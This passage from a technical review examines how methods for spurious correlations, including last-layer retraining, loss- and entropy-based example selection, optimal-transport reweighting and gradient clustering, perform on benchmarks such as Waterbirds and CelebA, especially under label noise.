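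A few unusual majority examples can have a similar effect. On CelebA, men outnumber women by at most about four in any high-loss tail, so four more blond women at the top of the loss ranking would cancel the surplus. Their images could rank there because they are hard to classify or mislabelled. Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in CelebA in 2023, but the Gaussian model treats every label as correct.

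The proposition also assumes two groups per class. With two spurious attributes, as in UrbanCars, each class contains four groups. Examples with only a misleading background, only a misleading object, or both can each have a different average logit. A pair of tails that balances the backgrounds may still leave the objects unbalanced.

Finally, a selection with equal group counts can still be unrepresentative of the groups. EVaLS takes the minority examples on which the model does worst and the majority examples on which it does best, and discards the middle of both distributions. A balanced random sample, such as the one used in deep feature reweighting, includes easy and hard examples from every group. Two selections with the same group counts could therefore lead to different last layers, and the proposition doesn't cover this possibility.

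## How much of the gain comes from better group balance

On CelebA, EVaLS probably retrains the last layer on a set with four to ten blond women for every blond man, yet it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%. A reweighting set can evidently help even when its groups are unequal. Part of the improvement could come from balancing the classes, from the particular examples selected, or from fitting the last layer to images the network wasn't trained on.

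### A first explanation: collapsed features

The last possibility arose from a result that LaBonte and colleagues called a "free lunch". They split the training set in two, trained an ERM model on the larger part, and retrained its last layer on the smaller part, balancing the classes both times. For CivilComments, they merged the identities into a single attribute, which gives four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 77.9%, compared with 60.2% for ERM on the whole training set. Both parts had the same group imbalance, so LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the gain.

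*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill et al., December 2025) starts with a possible explanation of why last-layer retraining works, based on neural collapse, the tendency of the features of all training examples in a class to shrink toward the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would be biased toward them. Held-out features don't collapse, so the minority examples stay distinct. Retraining on these features by gradient descent would then move the last layer toward the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Earlier theory links this classifier to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

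The experiments contradicted both halves of this hypothesis. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by

NC₁ = (1/K)·tr(Σ_within·Σ_between⁺)

where K is the number of classes, the two matrices describe how features vary within and between classes, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would make NC₁ zero. On all four standard datasets, it fell in the first few epochs and then stayed fairly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data remained within a factor of ten of each other.

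The retrained last layer was also still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest held-out margin did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. This last test is the weakest because Hill and colleagues computed the smallest margin only over correctly classified examples, leaving out the errors that lower worst-group accuracy.

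### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues tested whether group balance explained the gain. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples in the same class. This ratio is about 0.05 in the Waterbirds training set and 0.06 among blond people in CelebA. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in the training set and, separately, in the held-out set, while keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they trained ERM models on the two sets combined, so that retraining had no advantage in data.

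Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out ratio was lower. A model retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as an ERM model trained at that ratio, and this was clearest on CivilComments. The pattern also held for a Swin Transformer, a different type of network, on Waterbirds and CelebA.

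The table shows how closely the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ERM models were correlated. The averages are over five coefficients per dataset.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.932 | 0.898 to 0.961 |
| CelebA | 0.745 | 0.348 to 0.929 |
| CivilComments | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.795 | 0.740 to 0.871 |

These correlations are harder to interpret than the gains and losses. The paper's appendix lists one coefficient for each held-out ratio, which suggests that each coefficient compares models across the five training ratios. If so, a high value means that retrained models did better when their first training was better balanced. It doesn't measure the effect of balancing the held-out set, so the direct comparison between the two ratios is better evidence.

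In an earlier experiment, LaBonte and colleagues tested how much partial balance helps. They started with a group-balanced reweighting set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 examples from each group. Keeping a quarter of the blond men left 23 of them and 161 blond women, so men made up 12.5% of the blond class. Across the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group data gave, on average, 67% of the total gain over ERM without class balancing.

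That helps explain EVaLS's result on CelebA, where men make up an estimated 9% to 21% of the blond selection. But every set in this experiment had the same number of examples from each class, so some of the 67% came from class balance. The sets also need a minimum number of worst-group examples, since results on Waterbirds were poor when fewer than ten worst-group images remained.

### Class balancing as a baseline

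Class balancing needs no group labels and no losses. It can mean cutting every class to the size of the smallest, drawing examples from each class equally often, or giving the rarer class more weight. LaBonte and colleagues compared it with group balancing by retraining the last layer on half of each validation set, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Balance during retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
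|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes provides 32 of the 45 points gained by balancing the groups on CelebA, and 23 of the 24 on CivilComments. It provides no gain on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. A loss-based method's gain is therefore evidence that it inferred the groups successfully only if it beats class-balanced retraining, not just ERM.

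In CelebA's validation set, class balancing raises the weight of blond men from 0.9% to 3.0% of the total. But men still make up 6% of the blond people and 49% of the others, so gender predicts hair color as well as before. The retrained model can still do better on blond men because it predicts "blond" more readily for everyone. Hill and colleagues measure balance against equal shares for all groups, so their explanation covers both this effect and a weaker spurious correlation.

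Hill and colleagues' explanation of the "free lunch" depends on how LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in the first training. Drawing equally from each class can badly damage worst-group accuracy when the whole network trains on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids this instability and repairs much of the damage, so the gain looks larger than it would from a better starting model. When Hill and colleagues left the classes unbalanced in both stages, retraining on an equally imbalanced held-out set either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than a standard deviation. With class balancing, three combinations of first training and retraining on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, so balance may not explain the whole gain.

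Hill and colleagues describe automatic feature reweighting (AFR) as implicit group balancing. At γ = 0, AFR's weights balance only the classes, but Qiu and colleagues still saw a significant gain over ERM on Waterbirds. The table compares each group's share of the weight at γ = 0, calculated from the training counts, with the shares given earlier for γ = 4.4.

| Group | γ = 0 | γ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
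| Landbirds on land (majority) | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 2.5% | 31% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 47.5% | 31% |

On Waterbirds, class balancing alone gives the two minority groups 5% of the weight, compared with 46% at γ = 4.4. Almost all of the balancing within classes therefore comes from the model's errors.

Implicit balancing is a less convincing explanation on MultiNLI, where AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 73.4%. Qiu and colleagues searched values of γ between 100 and 100,000 there. Even at γ = 100, an example whose correct label has a 10% probability gets only 1/22,000 of the weight of one whose correct label has a probability near zero. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to confident mistakes, and in Just Train Twice only 2.2% of the MultiNLI errors came from the worst group.

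### The balanced validation set of Waterbirds

Methods compared on Waterbirds can face tasks of very different difficulty, depending on whether they retrain on validation data. The standard validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so, unlike in the training set, the background does not predict the label. Half of the validation set contains about 300 minority images, more than the 240 in the entire training set.

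LaBonte and colleagues ran class-balanced retraining on data from both sources. The worst-group accuracies for held-out training data are the best of four splits.

| Source of retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of training set | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |
| Half of validation set | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |

The source of the retraining data makes a difference of 15 points on Waterbirds and less than one on CelebA, whose validation set is about as imbalanced as its training set. Differences in the amount of data may contribute, but the balanced validation images in Waterbirds help even without retraining. When LaBonte and colleagues added half of the validation set to the training data for ordinary ERM, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.4% to 81.6% on Waterbirds, but only from 44.1% to 44.5% on CelebA.

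EVaLS (Ghaznavi and colleagues) and SELF both take their retraining data from the validation set. This makes Waterbirds a much easier test for them than for AFR, which holds out part of the training set instead.

### Choosing by loss or at random

In their earlier paper on loss-based feature reweighting (LFR), Ghaznavi and colleagues argue that it is important to select examples by loss and not at random. When 95% of the images followed the spurious pattern, LFR did much better than a random choice among the correct and the misclassified examples, but the gap nearly closed on CelebA when the first model's training data followed the pattern even more closely:

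| Training images following the pattern | Waterbirds, by loss | Waterbirds, at random | CelebA, by loss | CelebA, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.9% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 63.9% |
| 99% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| 100% | 86.3% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

In all three rows, 95% of the retraining data followed the pattern, so the main change was in the first model. When a model relies more on the background or gender, a larger share of its errors are on minority examples. Choosing randomly among its errors then gives a fairly balanced set, so ranking them by loss helps less. More errors also allow a larger selection, which may account for some of the improvement.

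This pattern suggests that ranking by loss helps mainly by changing the group shares. The comparison can't prove this, because the ranking also changes which images are chosen within each group. The swap test in Just Train Twice held the shares fixed, and the choice of images hardly mattered. However, that test retrained the whole network, and a last layer trained on fixed features may be more sensitive to the choice of images.

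Some of the SELF results show that the choice of finetuning examples can matter a great deal. On CivilComments, finetuning on randomly selected comments gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, while finetuning on the highest-loss comments gave 62.7%, even though the high-loss set contained a larger share of the worst group. The model still misclassified more than 99% of the high-loss comments after finetuning on them. A last layer can't benefit from better group balance if the features it receives don't allow it to fit the selected examples.

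The gain also depends on how the groups are balanced. Hill and colleagues found that group-balanced retraining on CelebA worked consistently better when they discarded surplus examples than when they resampled or reweighted the groups, although all three methods aim for equal shares. In LaBonte and colleagues' version, discarding scored only about one point higher than resampling (88.1% versus 87.0%), so the size of the difference probably depends on the training settings.

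### When equal shares are not best

Equal group sizes don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw accuracy fall as the group ratio approached one, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' earlier result for equal sampling on that dataset.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, search for the best weights directly. They train a network on 90% of the training data and use the other 10% to retrain the last layer. Half of the validation set, with group labels, serves as a target. After each retraining, they estimate how a little more weight on example i would change the target loss:

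influence of i = −g_targetᵀ·H⁻¹·gᵢ

Here g_target is the gradient of the target loss and gᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss, both with respect to the last layer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If an example's influence is negative, giving it more weight would reduce the target loss. The method adjusts every example's weight accordingly, emphasizing the groups with the highest loss most, then retrains the last layer and repeats.

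The table compares its worst-group accuracies with those of deep feature reweighting, which uses equal groups. The middle row shows a simplified version of the new method without H. Qiao and colleagues use sixteen overlapping groups on CivilComments, while LaBonte's and Hill's teams each use four, so the last column isn't comparable with the CivilComments results above.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
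|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Influence weights without H | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Influence weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

The groups had unequal total weights in the best models on all four datasets. Minority groups gained weight, but some majority groups did not lose any. On MultiNLI, the method beat retraining on equal groups by 3.8 points, but it also retrained on 20,617 examples, compared with roughly 1,800 in a balanced subset of half the validation set. The simplified version used the same 20,617 examples and did no better than deep feature reweighting, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain.

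The weights also varied widely within each group, and Qiao and colleagues optimized the variation within and between groups together. Their results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from unequal group shares and how much from favoring particular examples within a group.

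## Mislabelled, outlying and hard examples

Suppose an annotator labels a landbird on land as a waterbird. The image then pairs a land background with the waterbird label, as a true waterbird on land does. A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both images and has a high loss on both, so a loss-based method selects the mislabelled image along with the minority example. The method can also select corrupted images and majority images that are hard to classify.

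### Where wrong labels fall in the loss ranking

In the two-input model, a wrong label reverses the sign of an example's margin. The table gives the resulting losses for three models that differ in how much they rely on the bird (c) and the background (s).

| Example | Margin | c = 0, s = 3 | c = 1, s = 2 | c = 2, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, right label | c + s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
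| Minority, right label | c − s | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Majority, wrong label | −(c + s) | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Minority, wrong label | s − c | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If the model uses only the background, mislabelled majority examples have the same loss as true minority examples. As the model relies more on the bird, the loss on true minority examples falls, but the loss on mislabelled majority examples stays at 3.05, so they move to the top of the ranking. With enough wrong labels, narrowing a selection to the highest losses can therefore lower its share of minority examples.

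Wrong labels within the minority group can also hide examples from a search for high losses. A landbird on water labelled "waterbird" has a label that matches its background, so its loss stays low as long as the model relies more on the background than on the bird. EVaLS could then select it as a low-loss majority example.

A moderate number of wrong labels can outnumber a small minority among a model's errors. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, 5% of them in the minority, and a model misclassifies 80% of the minority and 3% of the majority. Its errors are 40 minority examples and about 28 majority examples, a precision of 58%. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 examples are mislabelled, that the model misclassifies 95% of these, and that the minority is still 5% of the other 900. The errors are then 36 minority examples, about 26 majority examples and 95 wrong labels. Precision falls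 to 23%, although recall is still 80%.

Low precision isn't always harmful. The majority-group images in the Waterbirds error set of Just Train Twice (JTT) were useful, but most of them had correct labels. In the class of 1,000 examples, 61% of the selected examples are mislabelled and would teach the model the wrong class.

Class imbalance makes mislabelling a bigger problem for the smaller class. The next table shows which Waterbirds training images would be labelled "waterbird" if random errors flipped a fixed share of all labels.

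| Images labelled "waterbird" | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 951 | 846 | 740 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 50 | 45 | 39 |
| Landbirds on land (wrong label) | 0 | 350 | 700 | 1,049 |
| Landbirds on water (wrong label) | 0 | 18 | 37 | 55 |

At 10% noise, the class already has seven mislabelled landbirds on land for every true waterbird on land.

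Jo, Kim and colleagues point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) that some Waterbirds labels are wrong even without added noise. In their version of Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong by design. In *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Oh, Lee and colleagues cite a finding that up to 40% of the labels in human-annotated image datasets can be wrong.

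### Accuracy under random label noise

Both papers flipped a random share of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, then measured worst-group accuracy. In the table, the results for ERM, JTT, Learning from Failure and entropy-based debiasing come from Oh and colleagues, and the rest come from Jo and colleagues. KNN-RAD is a 2024 method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors, then retrains the last layer.

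| Method | Waterbirds, no noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, no noise | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 48.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 5.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
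| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| Entropy-based debiasing | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

ERM loses only a few points of accuracy, but JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls to 13.5% at 20% noise. That is far worse than guessing, so the final model has largely learned to give the wrong answer. This can happen because JTT upweights errors so heavily. About 959 of the 4,795 training labels are wrong at this noise level. If the first model misclassifies even half of those images, and JTT adds each error 100 times, wrong labels probably outnumber right ones in the new training set.

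Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) falls below ERM on Waterbirds once 10% of the labels are wrong. SELF reached only 14.7% at 20% noise in a separate test by Jo and colleagues.

Group DRO also does badly, even though it doesn't have to infer any groups, so better group inference alone wouldn't make these methods robust to noise. This may be because wrong labels put examples into the wrong groups. At 10% noise, a group defined by the label "waterbird" and a land background would consist mostly of landbirds, and group DRO would give that group extra weight whenever its loss was high.

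AFR is less sensitive to noise on CivilComments, where 30% noise lowers its worst-group accuracy only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to choosing the settings on clean validation data, which favors nearly uniform weights when high-loss examples are unreliable. AFR still balances the classes, which provides most of the available gain on this dataset.

### Using uncertainty instead of loss

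Entropy-based debiasing, the 2022 method of Oh and colleagues, looks for examples on which the model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ·log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one class dominates. Unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on the label in the dataset.

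In the two-input model with c = 1 and s = 2, the entropy is 0.19 for majority images, where the bird and the background point to the same class, and 0.58 for minority images, where they conflict. A wrong label doesn't change the entropy, so a mislabelled landbird on land has the same low entropy as a correctly labelled one, and a search for high entropy misses it.

Oh and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression on many binary features, each of which gives some independent information about the true class. Random label noise at a rate η multiplies every coefficient by 1 − 2η, so 30% noise shrinks the outputs to 40% of their former size but doesn't change the ranking of examples by uncertainty. The highest-entropy examples tend to have few of the features typical of their true class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the data as a whole, whereas they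 are more common among high-loss examples.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so the model can't memorize individual labels. It also doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. An indistinct bird on its usual background can have high entropy too, so the method doesn't solve the problem of hard majority examples.

A real network needs extra measures to keep its uncertainty informative. For example, when a network memorizes a mislabelled image, its prediction shifts from the true class to the given one and passes through a stage of high entropy, which makes the image look like a minority example. To reduce the influence of mislabelled images, the method trains its first network with the loss 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label. This loss is twice the generalized cross-entropy of Learning from Failure with q = 1. The method also penalizes overconfident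 predictions and averages the outputs of several saved copies of the network. It then selects the examples with unusually high entropy, adds extra copies of them to the training set, and trains a second network by ERM.

On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the selected examples came from the minority groups, compared with 5% of the training data. When Oh and colleagues left out the special loss and the penalty, the selected examples overlapped much more with the mislabelled images.

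The method assumes that high uncertainty, rather than high loss, indicates a minority example. This assumption fails if the model relies so heavily on the background that it ignores the bird. With c = 0 and s = 3, the model is confidently wrong about minority examples, and their entropy is 0.19, the same as for the majority. Entropy-based selection therefore needs a model that has also learned something about the core feature, whereas loss-based selection works best with a strongly biased model. On clean Waterbirds data, entropy-based debiasing did slightly worse than JTT.

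Oh and colleagues also ran tests on Davis, a naturally noisy dataset of laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, whose groups are individual drugs or proteins. Oversampling the highest-loss examples raised the worst-group squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while oversampling uncertain examples lowered it to 0.79. This reduction is smaller than the variation between ERM runs, but the increase suggests that selecting high-loss examples can do harm even without artificial noise.

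### Comparing examples with a trusted reference set

Jo and colleagues compare training images with a small reference set of validation images whose class and group labels are known. They use features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on the task, rather than a task model's predictions.

The comparison uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of matching a training image to a reference image is the squared distance between their features, and only images with the same class label can match. The calculation gives each training image i a potential fᵢ, which measures how the total cost would change if that image had a little more weight. Images in regions that are overrepresented relative to the reference set have high potentials. The training weights are

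wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. The method then balances the classes, caps the largest weights and trains a single network by ERM.

For clean data, the Waterbirds reference set contains the 599 validation images from the two minority groups. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is therefore compared with waterbirds on land. Its background matches but the bird doesn't, and in an example that Jo and colleagues show, that mismatch is enough to give it a low weight. Ordinary waterbirds on water get low weights because their backgrounds don't match. On average, waterbirds on land have over five times the weight of waterbirds on water.

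Weighting training images by similarity alone isn't enough. When Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds data fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. A distance rule can give high weights to any number of training images near the same few references, whereas optimal transport divides a limited amount of reference weight among them.

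The paper also tests label noise in only the minority groups. On Waterbirds, reversing 60% of the labels in those groups changes only 144 labels, or 3% of the training set. But it leaves just 96 correctly labelled minority images, and the other 144 now have labels that match their backgrounds.

| Share of minority labels reversed | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | Optimal transport, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | Optimal transport, CelebA |
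|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD fails on Waterbirds because an image's neighbors don't reliably indicate its label when most labels in its group are wrong. Jo and colleagues didn't include AFR or JTT in this test. In the two-input model, mislabelled minority examples have low losses, so these methods would probably miss them rather than fill their selections with wrong labels.

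The strong results for optimal transport depend on a trusted reference set, whose composition differed between experiments. The set contained only minority examples when the noise was in the minority groups, and equal numbers of majority and minority examples from each class when the noise was spread evenly over all groups. Someone using the method on real data might not know which kind of noise to expect.

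The reference set can be small or imperfect. With about 60 reference images, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds training data was 89.8%. When random errors reversed 30% of the reference labels, so that about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were really landbirds, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. A version without group labels used the whole validation set as its reference and reached 89.3%, but the backgrounds in that set are already balanced.

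This method assumes that images resembling the reference set deserve more weight. That assumption fails if the features don't distinguish the classes well, or if an important group is missing from the reference set. Jo and colleagues do not resolve the second case. In the standard version, someone must also identify the spurious attribute in advance.

### Separating outliers by their gradients

Researchers who study noisy data often discard high-loss examples, while researchers who study minority groups give them more weight. Zhai and colleagues' DORO method ignores the examples with the highest losses and gives more weight to those with the next highest. This works only if outliers have higher losses than minority examples, as mislabelled examples do in the two-input model when c is above zero. Otherwise, DORO discards the minority examples it is meant to help.

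Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, use more information than a single loss value. They describe each example by its gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. For logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, the gradient is

(p − y)·(x, 1)

where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and x is the list of features. An example with an error of 0.05 has its features scaled down to a twentieth of their size, while one with an error of 0.95 keeps them almost unchanged. Correctly classified examples therefore gather near zero. Misclassified examples stay spread out according to their features, so two examples with the same loss can have very different gradients.

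GraSP clusters the gradients within each class using DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers. Minority examples should form a cluster because they share a bird type and background and need similar changes to the model, while a corrupted image should need a change unlike any other. GraSP discards the outliers and trains group DRO on the clusters, without using true group labels at any stage.

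This assumes that outliers are isolated, which is plausible for unusual image corruptions but less so for wrong labels. If 2% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 70 landbirds on land would have the label "waterbird", compared with about 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. The mislabelled images would have similar features and large errors, so they could form a dense cluster. GraSP would then treat them as a group, and group DRO would train the model to predict their wrong labels.

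The experiments don't settle whether this happens. Zeng and colleagues contaminated Waterbirds by reversing 2% of the labels and blurring or otherwise altering 3% of the images. They measured how well the clusters matched the true groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. GraSP scored 0.7453 on both the clean and the contaminated data. Identical scores are surprising when the data have changed, so the result is hard to interpret as evidence of robustness.

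The accuracy figures have a similar problem. GraSP and a competing method called George each have the same worst-group and average accuracies on contaminated Waterbirds as on CivilComments, so the table probably contains copying errors. On clean Waterbirds, GraSP's worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, above ERM's 60.8% but below George's 75.2%. The clearest evidence for GraSP comes from a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points, where reversing 5% of the labels lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 66.7% to 53.3%, while GraSP's stayed at 80.0%.

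### Scoring core and spurious difficulty separately

An image can also have a high loss because its content is unusual or unclear. Fazla and Hashemi therefore replace the single loss with two scores, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature.

For the spurious score, they train a deliberately biased network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, every example gets the weight

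exp(−loss / median loss)

When the median loss is 0.05, an example with that loss has a weight of 0.37, while a minority example with a loss of 1.31 has a weight of almost zero. The network therefore learns more and more from examples that fit the shortcut. An example's spurious score is its average loss over this training.

The core score comes from a second network, trained with the logarithm of the frozen biased network's probabilities added to its outputs. Suppose that 95% of examples follow the background pattern, and that the biased network gives a probability of 0.95 to the class that matches the background. At the start of training, the loss gradient at each of the new network's outputs has size 0.05 for a majority example and 0.95 for a minority example. Multiplied by the groups' shares of the data, both come to 0.0475. The two groups' gradients therefore cancel for background features,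 where they point in opposite directions, and add up for bird features, where they point the same way. An example's core score is the new network's average loss on it over training.

A waterbird with unusual features on a typical lake should have a low spurious score and a high core score, while a typical waterbird on land should have the reverse. To check this, Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on only the birds or only the backgrounds of Waterbirds. The spurious score had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the background-only network's losses and 0.57 with the bird-only network's. Since losses are never negative, even unrelated scores would have a similarity above zero. Among the 100 images with the highest core scores, the core score had a similarity of 0.92 with the bird-only losses.

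The selection method first clusters the training examples by their losses over the biased network's training, dividing them into high and low spurious difficulty. It selects at random from the high cluster, then fills any remaining room from the low cluster. For small selections, the low-cluster examples cover the whole range of core scores, and for larger ones they are the examples with the lowest scores. The table gives worst-group accuracies for networks trained on 10% of the data.

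| Selected 10% | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-B | Colored MNIST | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score (EL2N) | 88.1% | 28.5% | 52.7% | 35.2% |
| Two-part score | 91.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| Minority first, then random majority (group labels) | 92.7% | 84.0% | 71.7% | 70.1% |

MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor settings as the spurious attribute. The UrbanCars-B result helps explain why the single score failed there. UrbanCars-B has 400 minority images and the selection has 800 images, so at least half of the selection must be majority images with high scores, probably including many with unclear cars or backgrounds. The two-part method can fill those places with a wider range of majority images.

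Most of the gain on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B seems to come from separating the groups rather than from the core score. When Fazla and Hashemi used true group labels for the first step, choosing majority images by core score gave 92.1% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on UrbanCars-B, about the same as choosing them at random. The core score helped much more on Colored MNIST, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 88.3%.

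The two-part score depends on the biased network learning the spurious feature first and learning little about the core feature. If some birds are easier to recognize than their backgrounds, the spurious score will partly measure the bird. A majority image with an indistinct background can also have a high spurious score and end up among the minority examples.

Wrong labels also remain a problem. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird should have high spurious and core scores, because neither its background nor the bird itself matches the label. A true waterbird on land should also have a high spurious score, but it should have a high core score only if the bird is hard to recognize. Using both scores could therefore help detect wrong labels, at the risk of discarding difficult minority examples. But the method selects from the high-spurious cluster at random, without using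 the core score, so it would not filter out wrong labels. Fazla and Hashemi did not add label noise to any of their four datasets.

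## Groups that the loss does not reveal

Even when labels are correct and images are clear, ranking examples by loss finds only those on which one particular model does badly, and these may not belong to the group of interest. If a classifier does equally well on comments that mention Muslims and comments that don't, its losses can't separate the two groups.

### Attributes that barely predict the label

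In the Waterbirds training set, a water background multiplies the odds that an image shows a waterbird by 19 (95% divided by 5%). Most identities in CivilComments are much weaker clues to whether a comment is toxic. The table gives the same factor for toxicity, calculated from shares listed by Ghaznavi and colleagues.

| Identity mentioned | Share of non-toxic comments | Share of toxic comments | Factor |
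|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Female | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Muslim | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Black | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |

Relying on a mention of women or Christians helps a model little, so s in the two-input model is close to zero and the loss gap nearly disappears. Consistent with this, the error set of Just Train Twice (JTT) contained almost the same share of toxic comments for every identity. In MultiNLI, negation words are rare in all three classes, so most of the model's errors have other causes.

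The same weakness affects EVaLS when it chooses its settings, because its inferred environments are useful only if the minority's share differs between them. Within each class, that share differed by 17 and 51 percentage points on Waterbirds and by 14 among blond people in CelebA. In the smaller class of CivilComments it differed by only 0.8 points, and in two MultiNLI classes by 1.1 and 1.9. A model could therefore do equally well in both environments while failing badly on one group. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat both text datasets as outside the scope of EVaLS and report only EVaLS-GL, the variant tuned with group labels. These are the worst-group accuracies:

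| Method | Use of group labels | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Choosing settings | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS-GL | Choosing settings | 68.0% | 75.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retraining and choosing settings | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 69.9% | 77.7% |

EVaLS-GL gains ten points on MultiNLI, even though loss is a poor guide to the groups there. This may be partly because loss still gives some information about them. The worst group was about twice as common among JTT's errors as in the training data, and neutral pairs that the model confidently mistakes for contradictions because of a negation word should have some of the highest losses. The group labels probably explain much of the remaining gain. Ghaznavi and colleagues searched over 12 selection sizes, 15 penalties and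 two learning rates, which allows 360 different last layers. They then used group labels to choose the one that did best on the worst group, so only some of the selections need to help that group. On MultiNLI they also adjusted the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, which may be why average accuracy fell by only one point.

Without group labels, the gain in worst-group accuracy can become a large drop. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reran EVaLS with settings chosen by accuracy on the worst class. EVaLS's worst-group accuracy was 40.6% on MultiNLI and 38.9% on CivilComments, compared with 66.4% and 63.2% for ERM. Weak attributes can't be the only cause, because the rerun also reached only 58.3% on CelebA, 27 points below the original result. The paper's own method, MARLA, gives more weight to examples whose correct label has a low probability,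 but it corrects the last layer only along a few directions in feature space. It reached 69.7% on MultiNLI and 71.6% on CivilComments without group labels, which suggests that a cautious correction can benefit somewhat from a weak signal.

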